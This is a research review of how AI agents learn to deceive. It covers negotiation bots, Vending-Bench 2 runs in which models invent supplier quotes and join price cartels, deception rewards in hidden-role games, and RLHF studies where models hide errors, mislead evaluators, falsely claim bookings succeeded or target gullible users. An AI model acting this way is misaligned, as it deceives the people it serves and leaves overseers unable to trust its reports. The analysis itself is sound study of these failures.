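Zhao and colleagues say that their agents discovered new and varied strategies for dividing books, hats and balls. They measured reward, rate of agreement, diversity of messages and similarity to human language. They also plotted the best reward an agent could reach for a given limit on how far it strayed from human language, which exposes agents that win by writing gibberish. None of these measures would detect an agent feigning interest in an item. "I need the book" is good English whether the book is worth 6 points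 to the speaker or none, so an agent that only chooses among human-sounding moves can still mislead.

Another line of work studied negotiation over a price instead of a set of items. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, had workers play buyers and sellers haggling over the prices in real Craigslist advertisements, and released the conversations as CraigslistBargain. Their agents also separated strategy from wording, but used hand-defined categories, such as proposing a price. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) then used these conversations to train CHAI with offline reinforcement learning. In CHAI, a language model drafts several replies, and a second network, trained on the recorded negotiations, estimates which draft will lead to the best outcome.

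A seller haggling over an advertised item has much more to lie about than a player in the earlier task, where the only private facts were the players' own values. The seller can also make claims about the item's age, its condition or other interested buyers. When workers role-play these sales, no goods change hands, so no buyer discovers that a claim was false. The recorded price therefore includes any gain from a false claim but no later penalty. An agent trained on these records could learn to make false claims for that reason alone, though the two projects aimed to improve bargaining, not to measure deception.

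### Invented quotes in Vending-Bench 2

By 2026, language models could negotiate by email for a simulated year, and their deceptive moves had changed from ambiguous demands to false statements of fact. The best-documented cases come from *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones bargain hard. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

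The test does not train the models, but its instructions tell the model that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year, which puts the equivalent of an outcome reward into the prompt. The results therefore show how models behave when asked to maximise money, after whatever training their developers gave them.

*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes six runs each of new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context when it wrote the message, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes memory errors, which are common, and is close to Ward's condition that the speaker does not believe what it says.

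All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, the model calculated target prices for a new supplier, which came to about 79 percent of what it had been paying. It then presented them, item by item, as the prices its previous distributor had charged "for months", although it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

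Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the first was charging $2.45. GPT-6 Sol invented a quote of $23.99. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not paid for.

These cases are much stronger evidence of deception than the demand for the books in 2017, because the statements are plainly false and the model had access to the true figures. If the written reasoning reflects how Opus 5.5 arrived at its price list, the model calculated the numbers to suit its bargaining position and then made up a history for them. A further test of intent would be to tell a model that the supplier will match any price it names and see whether it still invents a quote.

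It is harder to say how much the lies earned. After the false quote for sodas, the price fell by 35 cents a can, or 26 percent, but the new supplier might have offered $1.00 to a customer who simply asked for it. Comparing models doesn't settle the question either, because they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of lying. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $15,515 on average, and never lied. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all lied, and earned $14,428, $10,537 and $9,235 respectively. Opus 5 made $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* includes fabricated supplier bids among its methods. Astra's result does show that a model can do very well in this test without lying.

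Deceptive bargaining has also come and gone between Claude models. According to Claude World, a third-party site, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered "exclusively" from them when it had been buying from competitors, and got 40 percent off. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the behaviour had largely disappeared in Opus 4.8 but returned in Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a lower offer from a competing distributor that didn't exist. One kind of misconduct can also stop while another continues. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games against other models. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but kept lying to suppliers.

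Models also give different reasons for behaving well. When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical options, it seemed to do so for fear of the consequences, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. It called one price-fixing scheme "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishment the designers might have programmed into the simulation. A model that reasons this way might lie more once it concludes that nobody will check. But a model that treats the simulation as a game may bluff there and be more honest with a real supplier.

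Vending-Bench 2 can't show which part of a model's training, if any, taught it to invent quotes. The model could have learned the tactic just by imitating human writing about business, where buyers often bluff, and the instruction to maximise the bank balance could have led the model to use it. To attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, researchers would have to run the same model from before and after that stage of training, with the same prompt and suppliers, and compare how often it lied.

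## Games that reward hiding information and changing beliefs

The model that earned the most in Vending-Bench 2 never lied, but in some other games an honest player will do badly because opponents can use everything it reveals.

### How often to bluff in poker

Suppose a poker player, the bettor, holds a hand that is certain to win half the time and one that is certain to lose the other half. The opponent can't tell which. The bettor may bet an amount equal to the pot, $P$. The opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call, which means matching the bet and comparing hands. Calling a bluff wins $2P$ (the pot and the bet), while calling a strong hand loses $P$. If a share $b$ of the bets are bluffs, a call is worth on average

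$$b \cdot 2P - (1-b) \cdot P = (3b-1)P$$

This is zero when $b$ is 1/3, or one bluff for every two strong hands. The opponent then does equally well by calling and by folding, which is why the earlier poker bluffing example used a player who is strong two times out of three.

A bettor who never bluffs averages 0.5$P$ per hand, because an opponent who knows this folds to every bet. Betting every hand also averages 0.5$P$, because the opponent then always calls. Bluffing with half of the weak hands makes one bet in three a bluff and averages 0.75$P$ whatever the opponent does, so the extra 0.25$P$ doesn't require the opponent to believe anything false.

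A program that plays for chips can learn how often to bluff without representing what anyone believes. DeepStack (2017), Libratus (2018) and Pluribus (2019) played poker at a professional level without using language. They relied mainly on regret minimisation rather than the policy gradient. Regret minimisation compares what an action earned with what the alternatives would have earned.

### Rewarding an agent for hiding its goal

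In poker, concealment pays because it wins chips. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, put it into the reward directly. Their agent, Alice, knows which of two goals brings a reward in the current episode. A second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. To Alice's ordinary reward they added a coefficient β times the mutual information between her goal and her action, which is

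$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_g \,\|\, \pi_0)\big]$$

Here $\pi_g$ gives Alice's action probabilities when she has goal $g$, and $\pi_0$ gives their average over all the goals. RLHF's closeness penalty uses the same divergence, but it compares the policy being trained with the starting model. If there are two equally likely goals, Alice's move carries one bit of information about her goal when she goes left for one and right for the other, and none when she goes up for both. A positive β trains her to reveal her goal, and a negative β trains her to hide it.

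The first test used a grid of 25 squares with the two goals in the top corners. With a positive β, Alice headed for the correct side from her first step. With a negative β, she walked straight up and turned only when she had to, which hid the goal without making her route longer. Strouse and colleagues then stopped training Alice and trained Bob to reach the same goal. He took about 30 percent longer when she was hiding it than when she was sharing it.

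In a second game, Alice could take the key to the correct door, or hide which door was correct by walking further for a master key that opened both. Bob started closer to the doors and could beat her if he knew which one to choose. When Alice was trained to hide the correct door, she went for the master key in about half of her starting positions. Bob then beat or tied her in much less than half of the episodes, compared with nearly all of them when she had no reason to hide it.

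Bob took no part in Alice's training, so her reward did not depend on anyone's belief. Mutual information only limits what an observer could learn about the goal. When it is zero, no observer can guess the goal better than chance, but a poor observer may do no better even when it is high.

This reward also favours secrecy over misdirection. If Alice's goal was on the left or the right and she always stepped the opposite way first, anyone who knew this habit could infer her goal from that step. A negative β would therefore penalise it as heavily as a first step towards the goal.

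### A bonus for being mistaken for someone else

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) rewarded an agent for misleading other players about its role. In the game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of the map. One red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green player cuts down trees for points. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The players can't talk, so their movements and shots are the only clues to their roles.

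Suppose red takes an action $a$. The reward depends on how far a blue player who updates by Bayes' rule would revise the probability that this soldier is red. That probability changes by the factor

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P(z)}$$

where $h$ is red's situation as the blue player imagines it, $\pi_z(a \mid h)$ is the chance that a soldier with role $z$ would take the action there, and $P(z)$ is the blue player's current probability for that role. Red receives a bonus of $-\log \rho$. Say a blue player puts the chance that a soldier is red at 0.25. If a red soldier would take the action with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.1, ρ is 2.67, the suspicion rises to 0.67, and the bonus is −0.98. If red would take it with probability 0.1 and the others with 0.3, ρ is 0.4, the suspicion falls to 0.1, and the bonus is 0.92.

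Red has no access to the blue players' beliefs during play, so its reward uses an estimate of them. Aitchison and colleagues gave red a second network that predicts, for each other player, how likely that player thinks red is to have each role and what that player would expect red to do in it. They trained the network to match the other agents' actual outputs and discarded it after training. Their system is a predecessor of GoodLiar, the 2025 system whose developers claim a first in this area.

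Under this formula, red can earn a positive bonus on average only if blue misjudges red's situation or habits. If blue knew exactly what red sees and how each role plays, the average of $-\log \rho$ over red's actions would be minus the divergence between red's behaviour and the average behaviour of all the roles, which is essentially the penalty that Strouse and colleagues used for hiding. This average can't be positive, so red could do no better than act like everyone else. Blue can misjudge red because vision is limited. A blue player who doesn't realise that red has seen the general may not find a shot in the general's direction suspicious.

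Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without. Blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when they had trained against red agents with the bonus and 0.707 when they had trained against red agents without it. The researchers put the score for guessing from team sizes alone at 0.659 and conclude that the deception left blue worse off than having no observations. But the 95 percent interval for the 0.617 figure runs from about 0.54 to 0.70, which includes 0.659, so the result doesn't establish that conclusion. The interval also overlaps with the one for the 0.707 figure.

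The bonus raised red's average game score from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 10. If no game ran out of time, these scores correspond to winning about 6 percent and 14 percent of games. The improvement appeared only at the end of training.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though the reward for winning was the same. Either deception did little to help red in this game, or it was too hard to discover from wins and losses. Green, which never received the bonus, did become more deceptive during training. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to look like green, so green had to avoid looking green to survive blue's attacks.

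### Planned moves and broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy adds conversation. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. They negotiate before every turn and then submit their moves. They need allies, but only one of them can win, and the rules let them break their promises.

In CICERO, which Meta published in 2022, reinforcement learning shaped the choice of moves, and a language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves. This design favours honesty about plans, because the language model's task is to write what a player with those plans would write. It leaves at least two gaps, because CICERO can change its plan after sending a message, and the planned moves don't limit claims about anything else, such as the phone call with a girlfriend.

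Park and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* argues that Meta's efforts to make CICERO honest failed, although Meta had celebrated them. According to the survey, CICERO made a commitment as France that it never intended to keep, and as Austria it broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking the human player who ran Russia. The attack on Russia could be a change of plan rather than a lie, and selected cases like these can't show how often CICERO deceived.

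*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often players deceived and persuaded each other in 24 Diplomacy games between CICERO and people who knew that a bot was playing. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talking began, used software to extract promises and suggestions from the messages, and compared both with the final moves. They counted persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

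| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken promise | Messages the receiver thought were lies | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% | not applicable | 8.6% |

People suspected CICERO of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other, yet by this measure it broke promises about half as often as people did. Suspicion was also an unreliable sign of lying between humans, who correctly spotted only five of each other's lies.

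The figures for broken promises are rough. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked their software, about half of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it missed 29 percent of those that occurred. It also misses false offers of a general alliance, because they don't specify a move. And it counts a promise that CICERO made sincerely and later abandoned the same as one it never meant to keep. CICERO's records of its planned moves make a stricter test possible, closer to Ward's definition, in which each promise is compared with the plan at the time of writing instead of with the final move.

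These results suggest that CICERO deceived people less than its reputation implies, but they are compatible with the cases in Park and colleagues' survey. CICERO also won 20 of the 24 games even though its attempts to persuade people succeeded only half as often as humans' attempts did. In 180 games between copies of CICERO, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

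### Choosing statements in Werewolf

In the seven-player version of Werewolf, two werewolves secretly kill a villager each night, and each day everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to eliminate a suspect. The werewolves have to lie about their roles to survive the discussion.

A language model may correctly reason that it should be unpredictable and still act predictably. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, had GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. Each time it correctly reasoned that it should choose at random, but it picked rock too often. In Werewolf, a model that they prompted to play had a clear preference for killing Player 0 on the first night. A Doctor, the villager who can save one player each night, could exploit this by saving Player 0. The same weakness would matter for bluffing,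 because a player who understands the need to bluff must also do it at the right frequency.

Xu and colleagues therefore left the language model, GPT-3.5, unchanged and trained a small network to choose among three statements or moves that the model proposed. Each winner earned 100 points and each loser lost 100, with smaller rewards during the game, such as 5 points for the werewolves when the group voted out an innocent player. That reward depended only on the vote, though a vote reflects what the voters believe. The network could learn which lies to use and how often, but it couldn't invent any, because GPT-3.5 wrote every sentence.

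Werewolves playing against copies of the full agent won 70 percent of games when the trained network chose among the proposals, and 61 percent when the language model chose among them. It is unclear how much of this 9-point gain came from better lies. Werewolves still won 66 percent when the network chose only the votes and the secret moves at night, and the 4-point difference from 70 percent is within the margin of error. In games with six people, who knew which player was the AI, the full agent won 67 percent of its games as a werewolf. A human in the same seat won 66 percent, and the simpler prompted agent won 54 percent.

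### A reward from the crewmates' beliefs in Among Us

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the language model that writes the players' messages itself. They think separating moves from messages, as CICERO does, limits how much the messages can improve. Their game is a text version of Among Us, in which four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each living player sends two messages of at most 20 tokens, and then the group votes on whom to eject.

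The beliefs that count are those of the living crewmates. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every one of them whom they would vote out now. It doesn't need a written answer, because it reads the probability that the crewmate's language model gives to voting for the true impostor. Adding up these probabilities gives

$$B_t = \sum_{k} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k)$$

where $q$ is a vote for the true impostor and $\tau_t^k$ is everything that crewmate $k$ has seen and heard so far. A crewmate who has just spoken earns the change in $B$ since the previous survey. The sum includes the speaker if the speaker is a crewmate.

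Suppose three living crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to the true impostor. If a message changes these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the total rises from 1.2 to 1.6, and a crewmate who sent it receives a reward of 0.4 times a fixed weight. An impostor who sent the same message would lose that amount, because its reward has the same term with the sign reversed. The impostor is therefore rewarded whenever its messages make the crewmates' beliefs less accurate, regardless of which innocent player they suspect instead. It also receives the ordinary reward for winning the game.

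Sarkar and colleagues also train the crewmates to listen by teaching them to give the true impostor a higher probability at each survey, so the beliefs used to compute the reward change during training. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out anyone who spoke. Freezing one crewmate's policy stopped this.

Crewmates with the full training won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of that gain came from learning to listen rather than from the reward for speaking. After both sides had trained against each other for several rounds, the crewmates won between 51 and 56 percent of games. The impostors imitated the way crewmates talked and accused others in return. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor.

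It is unclear whether the reversed reward taught the impostors this behavior. Untrained impostors did the same to a lesser degree against strong crewmates, probably by copying the messages before theirs. Sarkar and colleagues compared crewmates with and without each part of the training, but did not compare impostors with and without the reversed reward.

The crewmates provide clearer evidence about belief rewards, because they earned theirs only for making others' beliefs more accurate. They still often made up evidence. In one game printed in the paper, a crewmate says that Red killed Blue, but the body is Purple's and Blue speaks next. Red is the impostor, and the group votes Red out. Sarkar and colleagues call this behavior potentially dangerous outside the game, but they can't tell whether the models, with only 1.5 billion parameters, invented evidence because it worked or failed to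 remember what they had seen. Comparing how often this happened before and after training would help to separate the two explanations, but they don't report those rates.

### Whether success in games predicts deception elsewhere

Winning one of these games is weak evidence of skill at deception, even within that game. CICERO won mostly through tactics, and in Rescue the General a reward for deception raised scores only slightly. Training on one game also may not carry over to another. Xu and colleagues found that their network for choosing statements also helped when GPT-4 proposed the statements, raising its win rate from 23 to 35 percent. But the gain was only 5 points with six players instead of seven, and 3 points with eight, both within the margin of error. They did not expect the network to work if the rules for winning changed.

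In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) argue that familiar games are a poor guide to how models behave in deployment. Models may have been trained on strategy guides for Diplomacy or Among Us, and a model that recognises a game may treat lying as part of the rules. In their new game, also called LieCraft, five players secretly choose to cooperate on a mission or to sabotage it. The game uses the same rules in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital that allocates care and an insurer that handles claims. They report that all 12 models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were willing to act unethically, conceal their intentions and lie.

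The result makes it less likely that models deceive only in familiar games. But LieCraft is still a game whose rules award points for choosing the saboteur's role and more for a successful sabotage, so a model can lie about hospital patients while following its instructions. Olson and colleagues did not test whether the models that lied most in LieCraft also lied most in real work.

LieCraft also can't show what a reward for deception does to a model, because Olson and colleagues built no training into it for fear of producing better deceivers. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model to play the impostor, one with the reversed belief reward and one without it. Both copies would then try to sell the bicycle with the slipping gears, under a prompt that mentions neither a game nor a score. If the copy trained with the reversed belief reward lied to buyers more often,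 the reward would have changed its behaviour beyond the game. Neither Sarkar and colleagues nor Olson and colleagues ran this comparison.

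## Misleading the people who give the reward

Werewolf and Among Us reward players for deceiving each other. An approval reward, which is based on an evaluator's rating of the output, isn't meant to encourage deception. Developers use it because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't define in a formula. But evaluators can only rate what they see, so a model can also earn approval by making bad work look good.

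### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them a score. Instead, a person compared pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the agent on it while the person kept comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

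OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The robot could learn this without any knowledge of cameras or people. From the camera's position, a hand in front of an object looks like a hand around it, so both earn the same approval and training favours whichever is easier. Suppose that early in training the robot succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts at a real grasp, but in 10 of 20 attempts to put its hand in front of the object. The fake grasp then earns ten times as much approval per attempt.

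Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between what the developer wants, what people rate highly, and what the reward model predicts. Sometimes an agent finds behaviour that the reward model overrates but a person would reject. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training helps to prevent this. New comparisons don't help with the robot hand, because people who look at the new clips make the same mistake. The white lines worked because they changed what people could see.

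### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the evaluator. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5.

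The assistant can also switch off error messages before it installs CUDA. A successful installation still appears in the log, but a failed one does not, so the log looks as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts an extra $r$ points.

Suppose $r$ is 1 and the CUDA installation works half the time. When only the driver appears in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing the driver (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5), so she values the log at the average, −2.

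| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with errors shown | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Hiding errors is the best policy in the evaluator's eyes, although it is half a point worse than showing them. In general, RLHF in this setting maximises the average of

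$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

where $s$ is what actually happened, $o$ is what the evaluator saw of it, $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability she then gives to each possible course of events $s'$, and $G(s')$ is its true value to her. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better than the truly best one and also makes the evaluator overestimate more. In the example, her average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

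A more suspicious evaluator would remove the incentive to hide errors, but only if the probability she assigned to a hidden failure exceeded $5/(5+r)$, which is 5/6 here.

Suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10 percent of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver and collect 1 point. Stopping leaves a silent log, which an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that it hides a failure values at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown is worth only −2.5, but it looks better to her than stopping. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that when events fully determine what the evaluator sees, any suboptimal policy that RLHF prefers to an optimal one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification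 or both. The argument also covers DPO, since it learns from the same human comparisons.

The problem disappears if the evaluator knows the assistant's policy and updates by Bayes' rule. Knowing that this assistant hides its errors, she would read a silent log as a failure and correctly value the policy at 3.0. The same rule about averages limits the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion. But raters in RLHF don't know the policy, which changes throughout training.

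A designer could instead try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, the corrected version chose the right one three times, once by luck. In the fourth case, it still chose a policy that hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages are on, so the designer can't tell from the evaluator's choices that she values the two differently. With real evaluators, the designer would also have to find out what each one believes.

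### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes language models better at misleading real people. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a benchmark problem. They started with two open models of about 7 billion parameters each, fine-tuned them on examples, then trained them with PPO.

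For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. They didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they wrote a rule to imitate human checking. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mainly by running simple tests, about 2.4 per program, so the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

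The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in practice rounds, including those who blindly agreed with the model. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and no evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

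| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF | Errors in all judgements, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

After RLHF, people accepted 24 percentage points more of the model's wrong answers in reading and 18 points more of its wrong programs, counting only problems that the model had also got wrong before RLHF. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, the readers' error rate was 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance.

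The evaluators were no less careful after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead of approval, correctness improved and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the approval rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

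In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. Wen and colleagues don't report how often each model invented evidence, so their examples don't show whether fabrication became more common after RLHF.

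After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

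The programming model could learn to mislead evaluators without any idea of what they believe. Its reward came from two simple tests, and people also check programs with simple tests, so code that exploits the reward tests will often pass people's checks too. This may still count as deception by Park and colleagues' definition, but Ward's would require evidence that the model produced these programs because of what evaluators would conclude.

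### Missing text in the reading experiment

Wen and colleagues present their training as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but in training the program gave the model only about the first 480. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models did not receive the passages at all.

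The model therefore usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models each chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then reran the version with general preferences, giving both models the full passage, using the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed around 50 percent in the original. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their repeat of the original training, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but with these changes it didn't, so the missing passage doesn't explain the whole difference.

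Wen and colleagues defend both choices as realistic in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that human raters with little time can't check every answer against a long article. The point about raters has some force, since people do rate answers they can't check. But a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it has no way to answer, and the original paper didn't mention that most of its questions were of this kind.

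Nobody disputes that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but people disagree about what this implies for ordinary RLHF. The reading experiment seems to show what happens when neither the model nor the source of its reward has access to the facts. This is a more extreme version of Lang and colleagues' example, in which the assistant could at least detect whether the installation had failed.

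Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it also isn't clear how people would judge the repaired model. Its remaining wrong answers might be just as persuasive, but people might still accept fewer of them in total. At 49 percent accuracy, the model gives 51 wrong answers per 100 questions, and people would accept about 24 of them at the original starting rate of 46.7 percent. At 72 percent accuracy, it gives 28 wrong answers, and people would accept about 20 of them at the later rate of 70.2 percent.

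The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics didn't rerun this experiment, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### Targeting the users who can be misled

Chandna and colleagues exempt one kind of approval, feedback from a product's own users, from their criticism. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped lead the main experiment on such feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

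In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and an algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated model then held the next round of conversations, so unlike in standard DPO, it got feedback on its own latest behaviour. This makes the method work much like reinforcement learning.

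| Setting | What the simulated users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they want to do, such as using drugs or stealing | Encouraging them |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Apparent success, since they can't see the tool | Claiming that the booking had worked, or casting doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it | Leaving out the risks |
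| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agreeing with even the most extreme views |

The model behaved well in most of these settings before training, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

These users rewarded harmful behaviour by design. In the advice setting, for example, users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiment shows that further training can overcome a model's safety training if users reward harmful behaviour, but it can't show how often real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use.

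Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that only a minority, whom they call gameable, approved of harmful encouragement. The background information in the conversation described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character, the model encouraged one user and not the other. The model also learned to target gameable users when the background didn't say they were gullible.

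A model can learn to target gameable users even when they make up only 2 percent of users. Suppose they approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of caution. A model that encourages everyone earns approval from 2 percent of users, one that cautions everyone earns approval from 98 percent, and one that encourages only the gameable users earns approval from everyone. If the model can tell the groups apart, making one group smaller gives it less practice on that group, but the rewards still push it in the same direction.

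Williams and colleagues point out that a model has less opportunity to target particular people when the raters are paid, because it usually has no information about who will rate its answer. A trick then has to work on raters in general. In the example, a model that couldn't distinguish the two groups would learn to caution everyone. Chat products that remember their users give the model more information about them.

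### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed examples of harmless behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

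The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A user will probably find out that a ticket doesn't exist, but may never realise that the chatbot discouraged the trip because its booking tool had failed.

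Standard tests often failed to detect the harmful training, even when no safeguards were used. When only 2 percent of therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off its harmful replies. Reading conversations similar to the training ones worked better than these tests when the harm was obvious, as in therapy chats, but a model acting as judge often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

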